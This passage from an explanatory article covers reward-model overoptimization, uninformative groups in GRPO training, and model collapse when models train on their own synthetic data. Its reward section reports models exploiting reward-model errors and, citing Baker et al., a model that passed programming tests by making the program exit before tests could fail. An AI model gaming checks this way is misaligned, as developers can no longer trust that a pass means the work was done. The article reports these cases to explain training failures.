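| about 150 | 2 | 1 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Choosing from 150 answers mostly finds better ones, but with millions to choose from, the answers selected are mostly ones that score well because of the reward model's mistakes. By the last row, the entire gain has disappeared. For reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a similar curve, d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

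This is a kind of data drift caused by the training itself. The reward model was trained on ordinary answers, but the chatbot moves toward unusual ones that were not in that training data. The reward model's scores become less informative even though the model itself has not changed. Developers can stop training early, penalize large departures from the original model, or collect new human comparisons on the latest answers. Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models trained on more comparisons were less affected.

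The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot directly on human comparisons and found that quality rose and then fell in a similar way, sometimes before the model had seen all the comparisons once.

Models can exploit automatic checks too. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that learned to pass programming tests without solving the problems, for example by making the program exit before the tests could fail. Once the model had found this trick, a pass no longer meant that the code worked. Such a flaw is often easier to fix than one in a reward model, because a developer can rewrite the test.

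### When every attempt succeeds

A reward can be perfectly accurate and still teach a model nothing. A common method, group relative policy optimization, has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts with one another. In its simplest form, the adjustment for each attempt depends on

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure 0. If seven of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.875. Each success has an advantage of 0.125 and the failure has −0.875, so training makes the successful approaches more likely and the failed one less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero.

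For a task the model solves with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts has both successes and failures is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate | Mixed results in 8 attempts | Mixed results in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% |
| 90% | 57% | over 99% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 6% |

A set of 1,000 tasks that the model solves half the time gives about 992 useful groups of eight attempts. Once the model solves them 99% of the time, the same tasks give only about 77. They have lost most of their value for training this model, even though their correct answers haven't changed. They could still train a weaker model.

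One response is to filter out the uninformative groups. DAPO, a training system that Yu and colleagues published in 2025, discards tasks where all attempts succeed or all fail, and draws new ones until it has a full batch. Adding this step raised a model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 42% to 50%.

Filtering still uses computation on attempts that are later discarded, because the model usually has to try a task before anyone knows whether the results will be mixed. At a 99% success rate, it takes about 13 groups of eight, or 104 attempts, to get one group with mixed results. Larger groups are more likely to include a rare failure, but they require more computation.

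Developers therefore also replace solved tasks with harder ones, but tasks that the model almost never solves are just as uninformative. The most useful tasks are near the limit of what the model can do, and that limit moves as it learns. A company can estimate success rates from earlier attempts and choose tasks accordingly, but it still needs new problems whose answers it can check. Developers can also score successful attempts on something else, such as clarity or speed, so that their scores differ again. But if a reward model judges clarity, the model being trained can again learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

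## Model collapse: what happens when models train on their own output

A model trained on text written by an earlier model inherits that model's gaps and mistakes. Over several generations of models, these faults can build up, and researchers call the result model collapse.

The basic loop has four steps:

1. A developer trains a model, generation 0, on real data.
2. Generation 0 produces a synthetic dataset.
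3. The developer trains generation 1 on that dataset.
4. Generation 1 produces the data for generation 2, and so on.

In the simplest version, called replacement, each generation learns only from the newest synthetic data. Most early research used replacement, but the outcome can be very different if the developer keeps older data in the training set.

Collapse affects only the later models, because generation 0 does not change. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, also distinguish model collapse from catastrophic forgetting, where training on a new task overwrites an old one, and from data poisoning, where an attacker plants harmful examples. Model collapse is different, too, from repeatedly running one fixed model on its own output, for example by asking a chatbot to rephrase a text fifty times. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026)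 examines that process and points out that the text could even become more varied.

### Three sources of error

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, divide model collapse into two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the distribution, which are its rare cases. In late collapse, it produces a narrow range of outputs that hardly resemble the original data. They trace both stages to three kinds of error:

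- Samples are finite, so even a perfect model's output will leave out some rare cases by chance. This is the main source of error, and it disappears only with an infinite sample.
- Models are limited in what they can represent. A single bell curve can't describe data with two peaks, however much data there is.
- Training is imperfect. It may not find the best weights, or it may aim at a slightly wrong objective.

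With infinite samples and perfect training, the limits on what a model can represent would introduce error only once. If generation 0 fits one bell curve to two-peaked data, its output has one peak, which generation 1 can copy exactly. The errors also interact, because a more flexible model can represent the data better but can also learn the chance quirks of a sample and pass them on.

Image generators can also drift because their images contain traces of leftover noise. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in small steps, but developers stop the process slightly early because the last steps are numerically unstable. A model trained on these images learns the remaining noise as part of the picture and adds its own. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) proves that this causes drift even if every model learns its training data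 perfectly, and that the drift removes fine detail first.

### How a rare word disappears

Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of a model's output, and the model generates 1,000 words. The chance that the word never appears is

(1 − 1/1000)^1000 ≈ 0.37

If the next model estimates each word's probability by counting, it gives the missing word a probability of zero. Under replacement the word can then never return, because no later model will produce it. (A neural network rarely gives a word a probability of exactly zero, so in a real language model the word could come back, though it might be very unlikely to.)

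The word can also become more common. It has an 18% chance of appearing twice, which makes the next model twice as likely to produce it. Its frequency stays the same on average, but an increase only protects the word temporarily, and once it disappears it can't come back.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long words last. If a word occurs c times in the original text and every sample is as large as that text, its chance of surviving k rounds is close to

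1 − e^(−c × g)

where g is 1 for the first round, and each further round replaces g with 1 − e^(−g). After k rounds, g lies between 1/k and 3/k. For words that make up a small share of the text, the formula gives:

| Occurrences in the original text | Survives 1 round | Survives 10 rounds | Survives 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

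The formula doesn't depend on the size of the text, so a word that occurs once has the same 37% chance of vanishing in the first round whether the text has a million words or a trillion. A larger text helps only because it is likely to contain the word more often. Suresh and colleagues checked their results on simple language models that predict each word from the few before it. They generated a million words per round from a model of Wikipedia text, and the formula closely matched the number of surviving words.

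If the loop runs long enough, only one word is left. Each word's chance of being the last equals its share of the original text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) show in *Position* that the expected number of rounds until one word remains is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy, a measure of how varied the original data is. Given around a quadrillion words of public text, they estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. This makes late collapse less worrying, but early collapse remains a concern because the rarest words start to disappear in the first round.

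### How a bell curve narrows

Numbers such as people's heights often follow a bell curve, which has a mean (its center) and a variance (a measure of its width). Suppose the real data has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In each round, a model fits a bell curve to 100 numbers and generates 100 new ones for the next model.

The usual fitting method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the curve that makes the observed sample most probable. Its estimate of the variance is

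estimated variance = sum of (x − sample mean)² / n

where n is the sample size. The estimate is slightly too low on average, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. Its expected value is (n − 1)/n times the true variance, so with n = 100 the expected variance shrinks by 1% a round. After k rounds it is 0.99^k, and it halves after

ln 2 / −ln 0.99 ≈ 69 rounds

This is the same arithmetic as for a machine that depreciates by 1% a year.

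Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the estimate, so the expected variance stays at 1 in every round. The variance still shrinks toward zero in almost every run, because each round multiplies it by a random factor. A quantity that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends at 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of where it started, even though the average change was zero. Over many rounds, the variance shrinks in most runs and grows enormously in a few, which keeps the average across runs at 1.

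| Method of estimating variance | Average after 100 rounds | Typical run after 100 rounds | Average after 500 rounds | Typical run after 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by n | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.007 | 0.00004 |
| Divide by n − 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.006 |

The correction therefore slows the collapse of a typical run by about half but doesn't prevent it. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) similarly reports that removing this kind of bias from generative models slows their loss of diversity.

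*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) uses a simulation to show how misleading the average variance across runs can be. The researchers ran a version with a known mean and an unbiased variance estimate 10,000 times, again with samples of 100. The variance was below 0.05 in about 10% of runs after 100 rounds and in over 70% after 500, but the largest variance after 500 rounds was above 10,000. Xu and colleagues argue that collapse should be judged by what probably happens in a single run, because a developer trains one series of models and can't average over thousands.

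### How the mean wanders

The estimated mean changes too. A sample's mean misses the true one by a little, and the next sample centers on the mistaken value, so nothing pulls later estimates back toward the original. If the variance stayed at exactly 1, each round would add 1/n to the expected squared error. With samples of 100, the mean would typically be about one standard deviation from the truth after 100 rounds. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.)

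When the variance shrinks, the mean takes smaller steps and eventually settles. Under maximum likelihood, the expected squared errors add up to

0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 1

so the mean typically ends up about one original standard deviation away from where it began. By then the curve is extremely narrow, and the model generates nearly identical numbers around the wrong value.

If the variance estimate is unbiased, the expected squared error of the mean grows by 0.01 each round. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the expected distance between the original data and the fitted curve grows without limit, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the mean's drift away from its original value causes this growth. The variance also shrinks in the same loop, but this can add only a limited amount to the distance.

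Larger samples slow the collapse. With a million numbers per round, the expected variance under maximum likelihood would take about 693,000 rounds to halve. Xu and colleagues also show that the error of the mean stays bounded if the samples grow fast enough. If the first synthetic dataset is twice as large as the real one, and each later dataset is twice as large as the one before, the expected squared error never exceeds twice its initial value.

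Developers often prefer a generator's more typical outputs because they tend to look better, and this can greatly speed up collapse. Suppose that each round, a developer samples from a curve with 10% less variance than the one fitted to the data. The expected variance then falls by at least 10% a round, whatever the sample size, and halves within seven rounds.

### An experiment with a language model

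Shumailov and colleagues released an early version of their paper in 2023 and published it in *Nature* in July 2024. They tested the loop on OPT-125M, a language model from Meta with 125 million weights, which was small even then. Training many models from scratch would have been expensive, so they fine-tuned this one, which means they trained the existing model further on new text.

The real data was wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on it cut the model's perplexity on unseen articles from 115 to 34 (lower is better). The researchers then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. They fine-tuned the next model on the resulting synthetic dataset, which was as large as the original. They ran each experiment five times.

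In one setting, they kept none of the original data and trained each model for five passes over its dataset. The paper describes the result as "losing some performance, from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points. Schaeffer and colleagues read the graph in the 2023 version as showing perplexity rising, falling back a little and levelling off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. A rise from 20 to 28 is 40%, which would fit that description but not the starting figure of 34. On either reading, the later models had much lower perplexity than the model without fine-tuning, which scored 115, so they were still learning something from the synthetic text.

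In the other setting, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. That suggests a small amount of real text can help a lot. However, these models trained for ten passes instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

The decline was more obvious in the text itself. Given a passage about medieval church towers, generation 0 wrote about architecture, with some mistakes in the dates. Generation 5 listed languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Later models tended to write text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but they also produced a growing number of passages that the first model would almost never have written.

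Because so much of the text was repetitive, the researchers tried penalizing repetition. This made the results worse, doubling the perplexity compared with the original, because the models chose less suitable words to avoid repeating themselves. Repetition alone therefore doesn't explain the decline.

The design probably affected the results in both directions. Using prompts from the original articles would have kept the synthetic text closer to real text than if the models had written without prompts. But the models chose their words by beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and picks the most probable. This favors common phrases, much like sampling from a narrower bell curve. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) notes that earlier studies of language models generally used only one method of choosing words and mostly measured perplexity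 or loss.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to models trained from scratch, using versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2 with 9 million to 125 million weights and a collection of simple children's stories. Replacing the earlier data with model output again made successive models worse, whereas keeping all the earlier data avoided the decline. The "real" data in this experiment was also synthetic, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories, so models can get worse by moving away from their starting data even when no human wrote it.

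### Experiments with image generators

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues released *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, a study of image generators, in July 2023 and presented it at a conference in 2024. They called the decline Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease, which spread when cattle ate the remains of other cattle. They trained each new model from scratch, using StyleGAN2 to generate faces in one series and a diffusion model to generate handwritten digits in another.

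They measured three things:

- The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower score is better.
- Precision measures quality, as the share of generated images that resemble real ones.
- Recall measures diversity, as the share of the real images' variety that the generator covers.

| Training data for later models | How the researchers sampled images | FID | Precision | Recall |
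|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | Without favoring typical images | Rose | Fell | Fell |
| Synthetic only | Favoring typical images | Rose | Rose | Fell faster |
| Synthetic and all the original faces | Without favoring typical images | Rose more slowly | Fell more slowly | Fell more slowly |

When the models trained only on synthetic data, the faces developed a cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger with each generation and was obvious by the fifth model. The handwritten digits were illegible by the tenth. When the researchers favored typical images, the digits stayed readable, but the tenth model produced almost the same ten digits every time, and its recall fell to zero. Someone checking the quality of a few images might have missed this loss of variety.

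This is far faster than the bell curve, which takes 69 rounds to lose half its expected variance even with samples of only 100. Images are much more complicated than single numbers, so the comparison is rough. The cross-hatching also suggests that finite samples were not the only problem. Alemohammad and colleagues think the cross-hatching may come from the design of StyleGAN2, in which case each new model would add the same flaw to images that already had it.

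In the third row of the table, the later models trained on the original faces and a growing set of synthetic faces from every previous generation. Their FID doubled by the fifth model and then leveled off. In separate experiments, adding enough fresh real images in each generation kept the models from getting worse.

Later work has found ways to prevent or limit this decline. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) presents a training method that prevented it entirely when models trained on synthetic images and a fixed set of real ones. Khelifa and colleagues find that diffusion models which receive some fresh data each round approach a fixed limit instead of getting worse forever. If half the data is fresh, half of the limiting distribution is the real data blurred once, a quarter is the real data blurred twice, an eighth three times, and so on. They tested the theory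 on simple simulated data and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

### Eight definitions of collapse

Whether a series of models has collapsed depends on the metric, since perplexity, FID and recall can lead to different conclusions about the same models. In March 2025 Schaeffer and colleagues reported that 28 papers on model collapse had used eight different definitions, often without stating them.

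| Type of change | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|
| Rising loss | Loss on real data rises catastrophically |
| Rising loss | Loss is higher than with real training data, by any amount |
| Rising loss | Loss keeps growing without limit |
| Deformed distribution | Variance shrinks toward zero |
| Deformed distribution | Whole groups of cases disappear or blur together |
| Deformed distribution | Rare cases disappear |
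| Deformed distribution | Models produce things that real data would never contain |
| Worse scaling | Performance no longer improves with more data as it would with real data |

Papers that use the first definition often don't say how large a catastrophic rise is.

A simple example meets half of these definitions. Suppose a model fits a straight line to some points, generates new points by adding random noise to the line, and passes them to the next model. Under replacement, the line drifts further and further from the true line, as the mean of the bell curve does. According to the table in Schaeffer and colleagues' paper, this counts as collapse under all three definitions based on loss and the one based on scaling. It meets none of the four definitions based on the shape of the distribution, because the noise is the same size in every round and so the points never bunch together.

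The OPT-125M experiment is also a mixed case. Its loss leveled off instead of growing without limit, but it stayed above the first model's loss, which is collapse if any increase counts. The strange new passages also count as things that real data would never contain. Schaeffer and colleagues say the results don't show rare cases disappearing. This is debatable because later models wrote more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, as would be expected if they were losing rare text.

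The clearest disagreement is over the face generators whose FID doubled and then leveled off. Alemohammad and colleagues saw a failure because the images were worse than the first model's. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that keeping the old data had avoided collapse, because the images had stopped getting worse. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Alemohammad's team counted any increase in loss as collapse, while Gerstgrasser's counted only unlimited growth. Schaeffer co-wrote both papers that make this comparison, so the comparison isn't from a neutral party. The graph covers too few generations to show whether the plateau would have lasted.

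Definitions based on average loss can also miss the damage from early collapse. Suppose 1% of a model's test text is about rare subjects, with a loss of 5, and the rest has a loss of 3. The average is 3.02. If the loss on the rare text doubles to 10 in the next model, the average rises only to 3.07, an increase of less than 2%. A developer watching the average might see no problem. But someone asking about a rare disease or writing in an uncommon dialect could find the new model much worse than the old one.

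## When training on synthetic data causes collapse and when it does not

Developers can often limit or prevent model collapse by keeping all earlier data (called accumulation), adding new real data, or checking synthetic data before training on it.

### Replacement and accumulation

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* compares replacement with accumulation in linear regression, which fits a straight line (or its equivalent with many inputs) to data. The loop starts with T real data points, each with d inputs and an outcome that includes random noise of variance σ². The first model fits these points. It then predicts an outcome for each of the same T sets of inputs, and the researchers add fresh noise to the predictions to make the next batch of data. If the inputs are independent and on the same scale, the first model's expected squared error is

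E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

The expected error of the nth model is then

- n × E₁ under replacement
- (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E₁ under accumulation

The sum in the second formula approaches π²/6, or about 1.645, but never exceeds it, whereas the error under replacement has no upper limit.

The difference comes from how much of each new error enters the next model. Under replacement, each model keeps its predecessor's error and adds a new one, so the expected squared error grows by E₁ every round. Under accumulation, half of the second model's data is the original batch, which on its own would reproduce the first model. The other half on its own would produce the first model plus a new error. Fitting both halves together gives the midpoint, so the second model takes in only half of the new error. The third model takes in a third of the next error, and so on. Squaring these fractions gives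 1/4, 1/9 and the rest of the series.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, which alone could have explained the result. The researchers therefore considered a third case, where each model trains on as much data as under accumulation, but all of it comes from the model before it. The error is then roughly (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) × E₁, which grows slowly but without limit.

| Model | Replacement | Larger synthetic datasets | Accumulation |
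|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10th | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The figures are multiples of the first model's error. In the researchers' tests, small language models also got worse even with larger synthetic datasets, though more slowly than under ordinary replacement. Extra synthetic data can keep the error bounded only if the amount grows faster than this, as in Xu and colleagues' example, where each dataset was twice as large as the last.

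However, accumulating data doesn't improve the models. The hundredth model has trained on a hundred times as much data as the first, but its expected error is 63% higher, because the other 99 batches contain no new information about the true line.

Results for other kinds of model were mostly similar. The researchers trained eight generations of a model that predicts the shapes of drug molecules, and its loss stayed about constant under accumulation. Nearly all the damage under replacement came in the first synthetic round. A simple image generator trained on celebrity faces ended up producing a single face under replacement. It still produced varied faces under accumulation, but its error rose slowly and it stopped generating details such as glasses.

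### Why more data can stop helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much gloomier conclusion, also using linear regression. They train a single model on a mixture of real data and synthetic data whose source is slightly wrong. If the synthetic share p stays the same as the dataset grows, the error from noise disappears but another error remains:

remaining error ≈ p² × c²

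Here c² is the average squared gap between the source's answers and the true ones. The model fits all the data together, so its answers end up a fraction p of the way from the true answers to the source's, and squaring that distance gives the formula.

Suppose c² is 1 and the error from noise is 100 divided by the number of data points.

| Synthetic share | Remaining error | Data points at which noise causes an equal error |
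|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 100 million |

Adding data beyond the amounts in the last column brings little improvement. Dohmatob and colleagues call this collapse, and by their definition one synthetic example in a thousand is enough to cause it. But the remaining error is then only a millionth of the gap between the source and the truth, too small for many users to notice. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of large-scale training on synthetic text doesn't necessarily make a language model worse.

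Changing the weight given to synthetic data doesn't generally solve the problem. A method that mixes in real data at every round can reduce it, but only if the supply of real data grows at least as fast as the supply of synthetic data. The theory also predicts that poor synthetic data usually harms larger models more. This can reverse once a model is large enough to fit every training example exactly, but even then the problem doesn't go away. Dohmatob and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 and image models supported the theory.

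The two papers don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions and ask different questions.

| | *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* | *Strong Model Collapse* |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of training | Many | One |
| Source of the synthetic data | Earlier models in the loop | An outside source |
| Error in the source | Random, and smaller with larger batches | Fixed, however much data there is |
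| Question | Does the error grow without limit? | Does the error keep falling with more data? |

Accumulation without new real data also fails by the standard in the right-hand column, because the hundredth model is no better than the first. A fixed error of 0.0001 is not collapse under the middle column's standard.

### When keeping the old data is not enough

In both papers' linear regression theory, a model only labels existing inputs, although some of the experiments used models that generate whole examples, as a chatbot does. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) develops a theory for models that generate whole examples. Each model is trained by maximum likelihood on the original data and everything earlier models generated.

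All the models are provably likely to stay close to the truth if the distributions are smooth enough and each batch is large enough. The required batch size grows very slowly with the number of rounds. Going from 100 to 10,000 rounds raises it by a factor of at most 16, even though the share of real data falls from 1% to 0.01%.

Without the smoothness conditions, collapse can happen almost immediately. For any batch size, Barzilai and Shamir construct a case where the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being bad, even though half of its training data is real. In another example, collapse eventually happens at any batch size, and larger batches may barely delay it. They designed these cases as counterexamples, and they think neural networks satisfy most of the conditions at least approximately. Still, the examples disprove the claim that keeping all the data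 always prevents collapse.

Accumulation can also fail at an earlier step, when software chooses which inputs a model will use. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) uses a dataset with 4,088 measurements of gene activity but only 71 samples, so a statistical test first picks the most relevant genes. When earlier models supplied the labels, the test increasingly picked the wrong ones. If the test drops a gene that matters, later training on the remaining genes cannot recover the lost information. Keeping the older labels helps if the relevant genes still rank above the irrelevant ones in the combined data. If the ranking has already reversed, adding more data of the same kind makes the test more certain to pick the wrong genes.

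### How much new real data is enough?

The accumulation experiments added no real data after the first round. In practice, people keep producing new text and photographs, but developers often can't tell which new items are real. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study this case using a Gaussian (bell curve) in any number of dimensions. In each round, they add a new batch of mixed real and synthetic samples to the pool, then fit the next model to the whole pool without using any information about which samples are real.

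They prove that the estimates converge to the true mean and variance exactly when this sum is infinite:

sum over all rounds of (real share of the new batch) × (new batch's weight in the pool)

The weight is the size of the new batch divided by the size of the pool including that batch, so the product is the fraction of the pool that is new real data.

The sum determines whether an error in the current mean eventually disappears. Synthetic samples repeat the error on average and real ones don't, so if new real data makes up 2% of the pool, the error shrinks by 2% on average. Over repeated rounds, it shrinks to zero only if these percentages add up to infinity. Some of the error remains if their sum is finite.

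Take a constant real share of 1%, with every batch as large as the original dataset. The batches' weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the sum is

0.01 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

The sum in brackets has no upper limit, so the estimates converge to the truth even though 99% of the new data is synthetic. But the sum grows slowly, reaching only about 0.13 after a million rounds.

Now suppose the real share is 1 in the first new batch, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. The sum is

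(1 × 1/2) + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 1/4) + … = 1

This is finite, so the estimates never reach the true value, even though new real data keeps arriving. With batches of 1,000, about 14,400 new real samples would arrive over a million rounds. A developer who could pick them out would get an ever more accurate estimate, but when they are mixed with a billion synthetic samples, they have too little influence to correct the estimates.

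A share of 1/√t in round t also falls too fast, but a share of 1/ln(t + 2) falls slowly enough. After a million rounds, these shares would be 0.1% and 7.2%.

### How long convergence takes

A guarantee about infinitely many rounds is of limited use to a developer who will train perhaps ten models. Turgeman and Tirer therefore also work out how fast the mean converges when the synthetic share and the batch size stay constant. While less than half of each new batch is synthetic, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the size of the pool. This is the same rate as with purely real data, although the error itself is larger. When more than half is synthetic, the squared error falls in proportion to

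1 / N^(2(1 − α))

where α is the synthetic share.

| Synthetic share of each batch | Growth in the pool needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Under 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | About 10¹⁵ times |

When 99% of new data is synthetic, the improvement is far too slow to matter. The error can also rise before it falls. In Turgeman and Tirer's simulations, which began with 20 real samples and added batches of 10, the squared error initially rose by 25% when new batches were 90% synthetic and by 62% when they were 99% synthetic. With no new real data, it rose by 74% and did not come back down.

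Identifying the real samples can therefore improve accuracy a great deal. In the simulation with 90% synthetic data, a pool of a million samples contained about 100,000 real ones, but fitting the whole pool was only about as accurate as fitting 100 real samples alone. When synthetic data is in the minority, the benefit of detecting it stays limited however large the pool is.

Turgeman and Tirer tried the same kind of loop on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10. When new batches included any real images, every later model had a better FID than the first, and the models improved faster with a higher share of real images. But when the synthetic share was high, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict. They suggest the simple model and training method may be responsible.

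A flaw that every model shares could also stop the improvement. Turgeman and Tirer's bell curves make only random errors, which real data gradually corrects. Suppose instead that every generator shifts its output by the same small amount, b. The pool's average error, m, then settles where

m = α(m + b), so m = αb / (1 − α)

The final error is b when half the new data is synthetic and 9b when 90% is. *Strong Model Collapse* describes the same fixed error, but here the training loop amplifies it because each model learns from data that already contains it.

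*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) allows for imperfect training in every round and for models that favor their more probable outputs. It finds that earlier work underestimated how much human data is needed to guarantee stability when there are many possible outputs. It estimates that having ten times as many possible outputs requires more than 300 times as much human data per synthetic example, compared with ten times under the older method. A loop with less human data than the guarantee requires could still be stable.

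### Models that learn from each other

The web contains text from many models, and developers sometimes train a small model on a larger one's answers. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents these relationships as a network, with an arrow from each source of data to each model that learns from it. A model counts as collapsed if its error grows without limit relative to the error it would have with the same amount of real data.

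A model collapses if it doesn't learn from a stable source, either directly or through other models. A stable source can be real data or a frozen model. Any model that learns from a collapsing model collapses too, even if it also learns from a stable source. The remaining models don't collapse.

A model can train on nothing but synthetic data without collapsing, as long as all of its sources are connected to something stable. A model can also collapse even when most of its data is real. Suppose three models learn only from one another, and a fourth learns from real data and from one of the three. If the group's squared error grows by 0.01 a round, it reaches 100 after 10,000 rounds. If the fourth model takes 10% of its data from the group, this adds about 0.1² × 100 = 1 to its own squared error. The added error keeps growing because the real data only dilutes the group's error, which has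 no limit.

Adding one training link between models can change whether a whole network collapses. In another example, a frozen teacher model supplies training data to four students, and none of them collapse. If the teacher starts training on one student's output, all five models collapse, even though one of the students also receives real data.

These results describe what happens after endless rounds of training in which the models discard their old data. Large language models are also unlikely to form a closed group, since nearly all of them learn partly from human text. The danger is greater in a specialized field where real data is scarce, such as medicine, if several developers train on each other's synthetic patient records.

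Wu and colleagues also describe work by Vu and colleagues (2025) on networks where every model learns from all the others. Sharing data this way could improve the models, but it also made them more alike.

### Checking synthetic data before using it

A model's output contains no new information about the world, but a check on that output can add some. Suppose a model writes programs for 100 tasks and 60 of the programs work. All 60 pass a set of tests, as do 4 of the 40 faulty ones. Of the 64 programs that pass, 94% work, so the next model learns from much better examples than the first model usually produces. The improvement comes from the tests, whose author knew what the programs should do.

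Proof checkers are stricter, because they accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. Human selection can help where no automatic check exists, such as when choosing the clearer of two explanations. Barzilai and Shamir cite three studies in which even a small amount of feedback based on the truth greatly reduced the risk of collapse. Marchi and colleagues are more cautious, writing that filtering can delay the decline but takes a lot of computation and depends on how good the checker is.

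Keeping only correct answers can make synthetic data less varied, even if the checker makes no mistakes. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the model solves 90% of the easy ones but only 10% of the hard ones. If the developer keeps every correct answer, hard tasks fall from 50% of the data to 10%, so the next model trains on few of them. The developer can avoid this by generating more attempts at the hard tasks and keeping the same number of correct answers for each task.

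Human preferences can narrow the data in a similar way. Suppose 10% of a model's pictures are in an unusual style, and people are half as likely to keep one of these as a picture in a common style. Each round of selection halves the odds of the unusual style. Under replacement, its share falls to about 0.3% after five rounds, whereas with random selection it would stay at 10% on average. Zhang and Chen describe a study by Qiao and colleagues (2026) that found biased selection can speed up collapse.

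### The dispute over realistic conditions

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions depend on replacement, which doesn't resemble how companies train large models. The internet text used to train one model is still available for the next, which doesn't learn only from its predecessor's output. Meta increased its training data from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama model to 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third. Developers are also getting better at filtering data, and the synthetic text that people post online is improving. The leading companies already have large collections of human text from before chatbots were common.

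For these reasons, Schaeffer and colleagues expect that average performance will not fall catastrophically or get worse without limit. But they expect models to lose rare cases, though they don't know how many or how fast. They also say it is unclear whether the share of real data will eventually approach zero. In 2024, ChatGPT alone was already producing about a thousandth as many words a day as all of humanity.

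Schaeffer and colleagues set out to assess the main stage of training, and the objection to replacement is convincing there. They acknowledge that other stages may differ. The objection is weaker when a company repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own latest answers, which is much closer to replacement.

Full accumulation isn't entirely realistic either, because the amount of training grows with each round. If every round adds a batch of the same size and each new model trains on the whole pool, ten models need 55 batches' worth of training, compared with ten batches' worth under replacement. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan et al., 2025) tested a compromise in which all the data accumulates but each model trains on a fixed-size sample of it. Performance worsened gradually, without the explosive decline that replacement can cause. A slow decline could still matter to a company that expects each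 model to be better than the last.

Loss of rare cases can also be hard to detect, even when every round of training includes fresh real data. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image generators on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. They treated bags as the rare category and deliberately distorted some of the synthetic data. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. A count of bags would not have revealed this loss, because the classifier was labeling distorted pictures of other things as bags while typical bags drifted away from the center of the category. The models trained on small datasets and discarded old synthetic data, so the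 speed of the decline is weak evidence about how fast large models would decline.

The mathematical results on both sides also assume the truth stays the same, whereas in practice it changes. Training on old real data keeps successive models close to the world as it was when people produced the data. A company could therefore avoid model collapse by continuing to train on an archive of human text from 2022, but its models would still be out of date.

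## Synthetic text in the data that real models are trained on

The risk that model collapse poses to real language models depends partly on how much synthetic text gets into their training data. The public web is the largest source of that data, so researchers have tried to measure how much of its text is AI-generated.

### How much of the web contains AI text

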